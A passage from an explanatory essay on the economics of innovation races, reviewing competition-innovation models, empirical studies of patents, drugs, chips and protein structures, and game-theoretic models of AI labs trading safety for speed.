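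innovations per year = 4 × n0 × (n1 + h) ÷ (2 × n0 + n1 + h)

The table uses an h of 0.5 and a p of 1, an extreme case in which the leader's costs are negligible compared with its sales.

| Toughness of competition (D) | Level firm's rate | Follower's rate, without copying | Time spent level | Innovations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 45% | 1.108 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 35% | 1.154 |
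| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 29% | 1.146 |

As D increases, innovation rises to a peak at a D of about 0.81 and then falls slightly, a shape economists call an inverted U. It falls because firms spend less time level. Between the last two rows, level firms innovate more than a fifth faster, but one of them also takes the lead sooner, and followers take longer to catch up. If firms were still level 35% of the time when D is 1, there would be 1.22 innovations a year, more than in any row of the table.

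A follower keeps doing some research even when drawing level would earn it nothing, because it can't take the lead any other way.

### When more competition always helps

How competition affects innovation depends on h, the ease of copying. With p still at 1, innovation rises and then falls as competition increases only if h is between about 0.19 and 0.66. If h is 0.1, followers catch up so slowly that firms are rarely level, and moving from full collusion to a price war cuts innovation from 1.09 to 1.00 a year. If h is 1, firms are often level, and the same change raises innovation from 1.03 to 1.29 a year.

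Copying increases innovation only up to a point. In a price war, raising the copying rate h from 0.5 to 1 increases innovation from 1.15 to 1.29 a year, but raising it to 10 cuts innovation to 0.39, because firms have little reason to pay for a lead that disappears within weeks.

In the fuller 2001 model, a leader can get many steps ahead and keeps doing research. Aghion and colleagues chose settings that roughly matched the postwar American economy, with growth of 2% a year and research spending of 2.5% of national income. With these settings, tougher competition raised growth, up to and including perfect competition. It eventually reduced growth only when each innovation was unrealistically large and copying was not too easy. A little copying usually raised growth, partly because it made more industries level, and level industries have two firms pushing the technology forward instead of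 one.

Depending on the industry, the theory allows innovation to rise with competition, to fall, or to do one and then the other. It doesn't imply that an inverted U is the normal case. This range of possible outcomes makes the theory hard to test from the shape of the curve alone.

### British industries from 1973 to 1994

The 2005 paper is best known for its data, which cover 311 listed British firms in 17 industries over 22 years. Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by the firms' American patents, giving more weight to more frequently cited patents. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average profit margin after deducting the cost of capital. An industry with a 5% margin scored 0.95, the median.

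Some industries patent much more than others for reasons unrelated to competition. Aghion and colleagues controlled for these differences and for changes that affected all industries in the same year. Their fitted curve was an inverted U that peaked at a margin of about 5%. On this curve, an industry would produce 64% as many weighted patents at a 10% margin as at the peak, and 69% as many at a 1% margin.

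Innovation can also affect competition, since a successful innovator may drive out rivals and raise its prices. To separate cause from effect, Aghion and colleagues used policy changes that made markets more competitive at different times: the Thatcher-era privatizations, the European single market program and interventions by Britain's competition authority. Using these changes hardly altered the estimated curve relating competition to innovation.

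They developed the 2005 model to explain this curve, so the curve is not an independent test of the theory. Two of the model's other predictions are better tests. In the model, firms spend less time level with each other in technology when competition is tougher, and the data showed larger productivity gaps between the best firm and the others in more competitive industries. This is striking because one might expect competition to narrow the gap by driving out the weakest firms. The model also predicts that competition has a stronger effect in industries where firms are closer in technology. In the data, those industries had more patents at every level of competition, and their curve was steeper.

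Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation. Research spending had a relationship of the same shape with competition, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who co-wrote the paper with others, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their theory of growth. The statistician Andrew Gelman then reanalysed the data in *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025). He suspected that fitting a quadratic had forced the curve to turn down, so he fitted two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, which would also let innovation keep rising or level off. The right-hand line sloped downward in all 4,000 of his simulated fits.

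Gelman still doubted that the curve was very informative about innovation, partly because some of the patent counts looked odd, such as the surprisingly high count for furniture makers. A short follow-up, *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (Gelman, 2025), reported that the result is sensitive to the assumption that all industries have the same curve. That is a serious weakness because the theory implies that the curve differs between industries where copying is easy and those where it is hard.

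### Different answers from American data

Studies of the United States have not found the same shape. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, looked at listed American manufacturers and used exchange rates to isolate the effect of competition on innovation. When the dollar rises, imports become cheaper and American firms face tougher competition, regardless of how much they innovate. He measured competition by profit margins and innovation by weighted patents, much as the British study did, but found slightly less innovation where competition was tougher.

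Hashmi suggests that British industries were more neck-and-neck than American ones, and he finds some support for this in the data. If American firms were usually further apart in technology, competition's tendency to discourage followers from innovating would matter more than its tendency to push evenly matched firms to innovate to get ahead. He adds that the two countries' results may also differ because of differences in the data and samples.

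Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, reached the opposite conclusion about American manufacturing. They found that, over more than two decades, technology advanced faster in more competitive markets, whether measured by patents or productivity growth. Measuring productivity matters because patent counts leave out unpatented improvements and include patents that don't make a firm more efficient.

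Hashmi's explanation accounts for a difference between Britain and the United States, but not for the conflicting results of the two studies of American manufacturing. There is currently no good reason to assume that the British peak, at a margin of 5%, applies to any other industry or period.

### Testing the motives in a laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can set the level of competition. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants acted as firms and could pay for research that might move their technology up one step. The researchers made competition tougher by reducing what two firms earned when their technology was equally advanced.

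When competition was tougher, level firms invested significantly more in research and followers invested less, as the theory predicts. Followers cut back most when the game had a short time horizon, which makes sense because they had less time to draw level and then take the lead. Tougher competition also reduced the share of pairs that were level.

This is the best evidence for the two motives, since only the payoffs changed between treatments. It doesn't show which motive is stronger in a real industry, because the researchers chose the profits and the step-by-step rule. Real followers may be able to skip a step or attract new investors.

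### Are AI labs level?

The leading AI labs look fairly evenly matched, since they keep overtaking each other and rivals match a new model within months, though the gap between their unreleased models could be larger. The Chinese labs are more like the followers in the economic model.

Price competition between labs with similar models should strengthen each lab's incentive to get ahead. Suppose two labs with equally good models each make $4 billion a year in profit, while a lab with a clearly better model would make $10 billion. Getting ahead is then worth $6 billion a year. If a price war cuts each lab's profit to $1 billion, but a lab with a clearly better model would still make $10 billion, getting ahead is worth $9 billion a year.

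Tougher competition encourages innovation in this way only if customers will pay a lot more for the better model. If the price war also reduced the leader's profit to $6 billion, getting ahead would be worth $5 billion a year, less than before. Cheap open-weight models could have this effect if they are good enough for most tasks. In the 2005 economic model, this cannot happen because the leader's profit stays fixed as competition gets tougher. To apply the argument to AI, one would need to know how much more a lab can charge when its model is clearly the best, and for how long.

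The effect of competition on innovation also depends on how easily labs can copy each other. AI labs learn from each other's published research, hire each other's staff and sometimes use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the worked example, easier copying makes it more likely that tougher competition raises innovation. But if every advance spread within weeks, no lab could expect to recover the cost of a large training run by being first. Labs can slow copying by keeping their methods secret, and a large training run takes time even for a lab that knows how to do it.

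The step-by-step rule describes AI poorly, because a lab that is behind can go straight to first place with a new model. According to Aghion and colleagues, the main results on competition and copying still hold if a successful follower moves slightly ahead of the old leader instead of drawing level, but they don't claim this for large jumps. If a follower can pass the leader by a wide margin, it avoids competing on equal terms, so tougher competition between equals would discourage it less.

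Even if the labs are level now, they may not stay level under fierce competition. In the worked example, going from collusion to a price war reduces the share of time firms spend level from 45% to 29%. In Vickers's auction model, too, fierce price competition can help a leader pull away.

### Why faster innovation is not always better

The number of innovations in the worked example is a poor measure of how well off people are, because in the long run half of the innovations are followers catching up. With D at 1, the industry has 1.146 innovations a year, but only 0.573 of them advance the technology beyond what the leader already had. The others still help customers when they restore price competition.

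Raising D from 0.5 to 1 in the example also raises average yearly research costs by 32%, while innovation goes up by only 3%. When D rises from 0.75 to 1, firms spend 12% more on research but innovate slightly less.

The price war may still be good for society, because lower prices can leave customers better off even when tougher competition slows innovation. Tougher competition can also speed up innovation that isn't worth its cost. The large spillovers that Bloom and colleagues found make the extra research more likely to be worthwhile, but that depends on how much each new step benefits society as a whole.

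The step-by-step models also assume that every innovation is an improvement, so they can't show whether AI labs that hurry to escape competition will test their models less carefully.

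## What have tests in other industries found?

The British and American studies of competition compared whole industries, so they couldn't show whether particular firms were racing each other. Races are hard to observe directly because a loser that gives up often leaves no public trace. Without the loser's records, the winner's product or patent looks like any other invention.

Rivals that spend more at the same time may not be reacting to each other, either. If a university discovers an enzyme that causes a disease, ten drug companies might expand their research that year, and each might have done the same even if the other nine didn't exist. To avoid these problems, economists have used confidential budgets, patent examiners' files, a database of proteins and laboratory games.

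### Do drug companies react to their rivals' spending?

Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson obtained internal records from ten American and European drug companies, which together did about a quarter of the world's drug research. The records covered 20 years of spending and results for individual research programs, such as the search for a particular type of blood pressure drug. In *Risk and Return* (1999), published by Britain's Office of Health Economics, Cockburn compares the race theory to a gold rush, in which everyone rushes in as soon as someone finds gold, and each nugget one digger finds leaves fewer for the others.

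To separate companies' reactions to rivals from their responses to shared opportunities, Cockburn and Henderson identified the 100 most cited life sciences papers each year and treated them as news that might start a rush. They also controlled for demand. With these controls, a company's spending on a program depended almost entirely on its spending the year before. Cockburn reports no correlation with rivals' spending, while *Racing to Invest?* describes the correlation as weak.

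The second prediction failed more clearly. A company whose rivals were 10% more productive than average, measured by important patents per research dollar, was itself about 2% more productive than average. Companies seem to have learned more from their rivals' discoveries than they lost to them. This agrees with the large spillovers that Bloom and colleagues found later. But the result covers patents, not sales, and a rival's success could still reduce what a company earns from its drugs.

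The result also complicates the usual complaint that copycat drugs duplicate one another. At least 12 similar blood pressure drugs followed one another onto the market or into development, but doctors may need several of them because patients respond differently to similar molecules.

The companies may have reacted to each other despite the weak correlation. In the OHE chapter, Cockburn points out that a company far behind may give up when its rival speeds up. If companies that are level with their rivals respond by spending more, the two reactions could cancel out in the average. Ten companies are also a small sample, and the data cover drug discovery but not the clinical trials that follow. The study is still evidence against the simple model in which every firm matches its rivals' spending.

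### Leaders and followers in disk drives

It is easier to measure who is ahead in disk drives, because anyone can compare how much data different companies fit on the same area of disk. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. This agrees with Reinganum's models, in which a firm with profits to protect does less research than its challengers, but not with models of staged races in which the leader works harder.

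A follower can also improve faster because copying an advance is easier than making one. Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, how easily firms could raise money, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use, and where there were many entrants. Rivalry should matter less in both cases, which suggests that easier copying was not the whole explanation. But the study measured innovation rather than effort, so it can't show that followers spent more.

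Igami studied why established drive makers were slower than new firms to adopt a new generation of smaller drives. To separate the effects of replacement, preemption and cost differences, Igami built a model of the industry with all three and fitted it to data on drive makers from 1981 to 1998.

In a 2013 draft, Igami estimated that the wish to protect existing sales explained at least 51% of the gap in timing between established firms and entrants. The established firms held back despite strong preemption motives and substantially lower costs. This is good evidence for Arrow's argument in a market where established firms faced real challengers. The exact percentage is less certain than the direction of the effect, because nobody observed the firms' motives, and a model with different assumptions about their costs or expectations would give a different figure.

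Igami also simulated broader patents and trade barriers, and found it difficult to improve on the industry's actual performance, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that the government should have stepped in.

### Intel with and without AMD

In the 1990s and early 2000s, Intel and AMD sold 95% of the processors in personal computers. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, asked what would have happened if Intel had been the only seller. They measured innovation by chip speed, which is more direct than counting patents. They built a model in which the two firms choose prices and research spending while customers decide when to upgrade. They fitted it to quarterly data from 1993 to 2004.

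Without AMD, chips in the model improve 4.2% faster, and prices are 50% higher. Intel's fastest chip improved by an average of 10.2% a quarter, so a rate 4.2% higher would be about 10.6%. Customers lose $12 billion a year overall, because they lose far more from the higher prices than they gain from slightly better chips.

A monopolist keeps innovating in this model because chips last a long time. By 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine. Intel therefore had to compete with the chips it had already sold, and without AMD it could charge more for each upgrade. If enough customers were buying their first computer, Intel would instead innovate more with a rival than without one.

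Goettler and Gordon also tested the effect of shutting AMD out of part of the market, because AMD had accused Intel of rewarding computer makers that used only Intel chips. Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle the claims. Innovation was fastest when AMD was shut out of half the market, and customers were best off when it was shut out of 40%. In that range, the benefit of faster innovation could outweigh the cost of higher prices.

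These are simulations of markets that never existed, and small changes in how customers behave can reverse the effect on innovation. The harm to customers from removing AMD is easier to believe than the exact amount of innovation gained. Igami and Uetake (2016) found that innovation in the disk drive industry rose with competition and then leveled off, which is another reason not to assume an inverted U everywhere.

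### How much does the loser lose?

Race models usually give the winner everything. Two studies measured what losers actually keep, one using patents and the other using scientific papers.

The American patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months. During that time, a second firm can apply for a patent on the same invention without knowing that another firm applied first. The examiner will later reject the overlapping claims because they are not new. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, searched more than four million documents from patent examiners for such rejections. They counted a pair of applications as a race if the second was filed within 18 months of the first.

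By this measure, 10–11% of patents were in races. The share was 15.7% in computing, 13% in communications and 4.9% in biotechnology. Marx (2019), who commented on the study at a conference, thought the overall figure was surprisingly high. An overlapping claim doesn't always mean two firms were developing the same product. In one example from the study, an examiner rejected 27 claims in an application by GoPro's founder for a wrist-worn camera harness, citing a 1982 patent on a harness that held a camera against the body. Those applications were decades apart, so they don't count as a race, but two filed months apart could differ just as much. But the descriptions in the paired applications were much more alike than those of other patents in the same field. The method also misses every race in which one firm gave up before filing.

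In the patent races Thompson and Kuhn studied, two thirds of the losers still got a patent, though a narrower one. To measure the effect of winning, they compared pairs of applications filed within six months of each other, where the order was close to random. Among the 100 firms with the most patents, wins and losses were distributed about as they would be if a coin toss decided each race. Winners did 14% more follow-on research than losers, judging by how often each firm's later patents cited its own earlier one. Some of the weakest losing applications left no usable records, so the true effect may be larger.

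Winning a race had no detectable effect on a company's total research spending or profits. Large companies run so many projects that they win some races and lose others. MIT Sloan's (2020) summary of the published version of the study reports that losers were almost three times as likely as winners to abandon the invention. Race models may therefore describe individual projects well but not the companies that own them.

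In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public database before publication, but the database keeps it hidden until the paper appears. These uploads let Hill and Stein find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had finished work on the same or a very similar protein before any of them published.

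In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded its structure a week before a team at Leiden University did, and published two months sooner. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and was cited 52 times in five years. The Leiden paper appeared in a less prestigious journal and was cited 39 times, or 43% of the pair's total. Across all the races, the losing paper received on average 21% fewer citations than the winner, or 44% of the total.

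If two competing papers get 100 citations between them, the one finished first gets about 12 more than the other. In a winner-take-all model, the difference would be 100. Most of the gap arose because losers published in less prestigious journals. Scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and newer scientists were hurt more than established ones.

Scientists greatly overestimate the risk of being scooped. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, who put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. They also expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner, which would leave it with only 29% of the pair's total. Scientists decide how hard to race based on the loss they expect, so competition can be intense even when the true penalty is moderate. In a companion paper, Hill and Stein conclude that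 this competition makes scientists rush and lowers the quality of their work.

The main sample covers only teams that had already finished, so it shows little about how rivals react during a race. Hill and Stein also examined teams that were scooped after collecting their data but before uploading a structure. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped later. They used the winner's findings, added more structures and wrote more about what the protein does. Much of their work was still useful, because they could change the project once they knew they had lost.

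Structural biology is unusual in that each question has one right answer. A second paper is therefore a close substitute for the first, which should make the penalty for losing larger than in a field where two teams would take different approaches. But the work is experimental, so a second paper also has some value as confirmation.

### Races in the laboratory

Laboratory games let economists see every decision by both players. *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a staged race, in which progress depends partly on luck. In their theory, the leader invests more than the follower, and the race is effectively over once the gap is wide. In the experiment, leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and followers didn't drop out as the gap grew. Players who were tied invested more as they approached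 the finish, as the theory predicts, but this is weak support because players in general invested more as they progressed. The experiment had only 36 participants.

The results of a later experiment were more favorable to the theory. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people play 470 races that involved no luck, based on the model by Fudenberg and colleagues. In each round, a player could invest nothing, buy one point of knowledge for 0.2 units of money, or buy two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each gained an extra point from the other's work. The first to reach 16 points won 20 units, and players who finished together with the same score shared the prize.

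In theory, players who are tied should each buy two points per round. If one player is at least two points ahead, the other should quit and the leader should buy only one point per round. The table shows the average number of points players bought per round. Long races started with players near zero points, and short races started with at least one player on eight points.

| | Follower | Leader | Level players |
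|---|---|---|---|
| **Long races** | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1.65 |
| **Short races** | 0.96 | 1.54 | 1.76 |

As the theory predicts, level players worked hardest and followers least. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. But followers kept spending on races they were very likely to lose, and leaders spent more than they needed to. As a result, players wasted money even in unequal races, where the theory predicts no waste, and they wasted more in level races.

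The extra point may have encouraged followers to stay in. Players invested more after a round in which both had gained one. They were also playing for a few dollars rather than risking a company, and a board of directors might abandon a losing project sooner than they did, or continue it for longer.

Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish.

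### Which predictions held up?

The prediction that rivals work hardest when they are level has the best support. It held for Kassab and Xie's players and for the level firms in Aghion and colleagues' experiments, although the two games had different rules. Evidence from the disk drive industry also supports the replacement effect, which slowed established firms that had good reasons to move quickly.

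Tests found little support for the idea that a small lead ends a race. Followers stayed in both laboratory races, and many firms continued as far as filing a patent application. The patent data don't show how often firms give up before filing, but they rule out the extreme case in which the follower always quits at once. Goettler and Gordon's model of the processor industry suggests one reason why followers continue. A firm that is behind can draw on the leader's advances, which makes its own research more productive. Without those spillovers, it falls too far behind and gives up.

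Researchers have not settled whether leaders or followers invest and innovate more. Leaders invested more in Kassab and Xie's game, where each point cost both players the same, but followers innovated more in the disk drive industry, where they could learn from the leader and had less existing business to protect. Both findings can be true, because a follower that gets some of its knowledge from the leader can make more progress with less effort.

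The winner-take-all assumption fits the evidence worst. Most losing applicants got a narrower patent, scooped scientists kept almost half of the citations, and Cockburn concluded that drug research offers many prizes instead of one. This matters for the earlier calculations of overspending because a firm has less reason to run a crash program if the runner-up also earns something. In the example with two drug companies, the crash program was the better choice partly because the loser received nothing.

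None of these studies directly measures whether firms spent too much from society's point of view. Cockburn and Henderson say they can't tell without knowing what the discoveries were worth to everyone else. But their results make the most extreme prediction, that racing firms together spend as much as the prize is worth, look unlikely for drugs.

### Which industry is most like AI?

The processor industry is the closest match to frontier AI. Intel and AMD released new products almost every quarter, and the performance of their chips doubled about every seven quarters. Each firm held the technological lead at times, and neither got too far ahead, partly because they licensed each other's technology. Frontier labs also release models several times a year and overtake one another. They have no comparable licensing agreements, but knowledge spreads between them in other ways.

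The drug industry is a poorer match for AI, mainly because patents protect new molecules well and new drugs take many years to develop. Patents matter much less in AI. Google obtained an American patent on the transformer in 2019, yet its rivals all build on that design. Firms in the rest of computing also generally regard patents as weak, and that is where Thompson and Kuhn found the most races. They suggest that strong patents may discourage firms from entering races they could lose, which would help explain why they found so few in biotechnology.

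AI models differ from processors in durability. A customer who owned an Intel chip could keep using it for free, but customers who buy access to an AI model have to keep paying, by the month or by use, and can switch to a better model without discarding anything. A lab without rivals would therefore have less need to improve its model to keep selling. When Goettler and Gordon ignored the durability of chips, the effect of competition on innovation reversed, so their finding that a monopolist innovates slightly faster is a poor guide to AI. Open weights are a partial exception, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it, as with an old chip. A lab selling access to a new model has to offer something better than the free models already available.

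In the processor model, two firms innovate faster than one when spillovers are moderate, but slower when there are none or when they are large. AI labs usually catch up with each other within months, which rules out the case with no spillovers. Their quick catch-up doesn't show whether the remaining lead is long enough for rivalry to speed up innovation, because followers also catch up through their own research.

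Like structural biologists and unlike chipmakers, AI labs often work on the same problem in secret and may learn of a rival's result only when it comes out. If their leaders overestimate how much they would lose by coming second as much as the biologists did, they will race harder than the rewards justify. The biologists could correct their beliefs by looking at what happened to earlier scooped papers, but a lab that fears permanently losing the lead to a rival's self-improving AI has no past cases to check.

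## Does racing make firms cut quality and safety?

Research usually improves with time, but a firm that fears losing a race has a reason to stop improving its work and release it. Most of the models so far leave out this loss of quality. The best measurements of it come from structural biology, the field of the scooped scientists in the previous section.

### Worse structures for more promising proteins

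In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) consider scientists working out the shape of a protein. Each extra month of work improves a team's result but gives rivals another month to publish first. Proteins that many biologists care about attract more teams, so the teams working on them should finish sooner and do worse work.

Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 structures from the field's public database. They kept only the first structure of each protein, since later teams weren't racing to be first. They measured how promising each protein was by predicting its citations from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about it. For quality, they used the database's own scores, which rate how detailed each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data.

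They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with proteins at the 10th. About 6% of the less promising proteins were in a late-stage race, and the share was about 4 percentage points higher for the promising ones. Teams finished the promising proteins two and a half months sooner, on work that otherwise took about 22 months. The quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower, so the work on a typical promising protein was worse than the work on roughly three quarters of the less promising ones.

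### Were those proteins simply harder?

Controlling for protein size explained much more of the variation in quality but reduced the effect of promise by only about a tenth. This suggests that the promising proteins didn't score badly mainly because they were larger and therefore harder to solve. About three quarters of the effect remained when Hill and Stein compared different projects by the same scientist, so most of it didn't come from careless scientists choosing the exciting projects.

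Hill and Stein's best check uses structural genomics groups, which governments fund to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have little interest in being first, and they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. The two kinds of scientist did equally good work on the least promising proteins, but as proteins became more promising, quality fell much less in the genomics groups. If promising proteins were just harder to work on, quality should have fallen as steeply in both. The gap suggests that competition alone lowered the quality of promising structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months. They consider 0.4 a cautious estimate, because the genomics groups may compete a little too.

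They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project. Those told that a rival team almost certainly existed planned to spend 11 months on it, compared with 17 months for those told there was almost certainly no rival. The group expecting a rival planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks, though it cut back more on repeating the main experiment and running extra ones. People may be reluctant to admit they would skip checks. Scientists in nine other fields also planned to finish sooner when they expected a rival.

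### What the rush cost

About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were not detailed enough for designing drugs. Later teams eventually made up about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but they usually had to grow new crystals and start again. If a rushed team takes six months and a second team then takes a year to redo the work properly, the two use 18 months of work to get a result that one careful team could have produced in 12. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on redoing such work since 1971.

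Rushing does less harm when later work can build directly on what came before. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who surveyed egg proteins from more than 700 species of bird. If Sibley had published after 350 species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. AI firms can often fix a released model in the same way. Economists who model AI races have concentrated on catastrophes because firms can't undo them.

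### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first such models. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

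A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's hostility. A team with a hostility of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with a hostility of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In the Nash equilibrium, each team chooses

safety level = maximum capability ÷ (hostility × number of teams)

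or full safety if the result is above 1. The number of teams matters because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five teams instead of two, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster when the maximum capability is 2, which means differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as safety.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
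|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, hostility 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, hostility 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, hostility 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, hostility 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility both raise the risk here. More surprisingly, so does knowing the teams' capabilities. Suppose there are two teams with a hostility of 1, and both know that A's capability is 1.6 and B's is 1.3. If A chose full safety, B could win by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.7, and B prefers a 70% chance of success to letting A win. To prevent this, A has to lower its safety level to 0.3, so that B could win only by giving up safety altogether. A then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If neither team had known the capabilities, both would have chosen full safety. A leader that is far ahead can be safe and still win, but that is no improvement if every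 team would have been safe without the information.

Teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but knowing every team's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only their own. With a maximum capability of 1 and a hostility of 0.5, two teams have a 56% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and a 42% chance when both know both capabilities. Adding teams can also make the race safer. With the same hostility but a maximum capability of 5, and each team knowing only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

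AI labs should not necessarily hide their progress from each other. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that would reduce hostility.

The effect of extra competitors also depends on other assumptions. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), the players don't know how much unsafe activity will threaten everyone's survival. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless.

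### More firms, same resources

More competitors do raise the risk in a later paper that Polborn co-wrote, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). The paper studies firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

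A simplified example shows why. Suppose the prize is $100 billion, and a disaster costs every firm $100 billion, whichever firm causes it. If the whole industry spent everything on speed, its total discovery rate would be 1 a year. The winner's chance of causing a disaster is half the share of its resources that it spent on speed, so a firm that put everything into speed would have a 50% chance. The interest rate is 10%. With amounts in billions of dollars and equally risky rivals, each firm's expected profit is

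(own discovery rate × (100 − 200 × own risk) − rivals' discovery rate × 100 × rivals' risk) ÷ (0.1 + total discovery rate)

The table shows the Nash equilibrium when the firms divide the industry's resources equally.

| Firms | Share spent on speed | Average wait | Chance of disaster | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 4.3 years | 12% | $54 billion |
| 2 | 43% | 2.3 years | 21% | $15 billion |
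| 3 | 50% | 2.0 years | 25% | $0 |
| 5 | 56% | 1.8 years | 28% | −$11 billion |

If a lone firm moves money from speed to safety, it only has to wait longer for its prize. A firm with rivals that does the same also becomes less likely to win, and the safety spending protects it only if it wins.

With more than three firms in this example, all of them race even though each would be better off if AGI never arrived. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical number of firms in their model. In UChicago Harris (2026), a summary from the university of two of the economists, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In the example, one of the five firms would expect to lose $11 billion by staying in the race and $23 billion by quitting.

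The five firms would all gain from a binding agreement. If each put only 11% of its resources into speed, the chance of disaster would be about 5% and each firm would expect a profit of $7 billion, though they would wait nine years on average instead of less than two. This may explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation, yet still develop it as fast as they can. Bueno de Mesquita notes that firms may support common rules for selfish reasons, because the rules reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals.

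### When more resources make the race safer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving racing firms more computing power always makes AGI arrive sooner, but that it makes disaster less likely when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more likely when there are more.

In the example, ten times the resources would cut a lone firm's chance of disaster from 12% to 5%. With two firms, the chance would fall only from 21.4% to 20.2%, and with five it would rise from 27.8% to 28.5%. Once firms compete, their number affects the risk much more than their resources do.

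The effect of extra resources on safety depends on whether a firm wants AGI to arrive. A firm that expects to gain from AGI spends on speed partly to shorten the wait. Extra resources shorten the wait anyway, so it can put a larger share into safety. A firm that expects to lose from AGI has a reason to hold back, because that delays the danger. When its rivals have more resources, holding back delays the danger less, so it spends more of its own resources on speed.

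A limit on computing could therefore make a race between two labs more dangerous and a race between ten safer. The critical number of labs in the example is two plus the prize divided by the loss from disaster, so it would be four if the loss were half the prize. Nobody knows either amount for AGI, so it is hard to say whether today's industry has more or fewer labs than that.

### People in an AI race

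*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher payoff that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

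Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference, and people's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The other results come from exploring data on 2,888 decisions by 338 people afterward. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 80% higher. When both had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third.

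The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. It was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first choice, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction for players who had just played unsafe. The effect of the rival's last move was much more consistent.

The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe gets 59 points, including half the prize. A single unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% treatment it adds only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected score rises to 99. A little unsafe play was therefore worth the risk in every treatment, and a player whose rival had tried it had good reason to respond.

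A setback in the game also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the results are better evidence that people copy a rival's risks than that they would risk a shared catastrophe. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded very differently to their rivals, and models that recalled the rules well often tracked the race poorly.

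### What if failures are bad for business?

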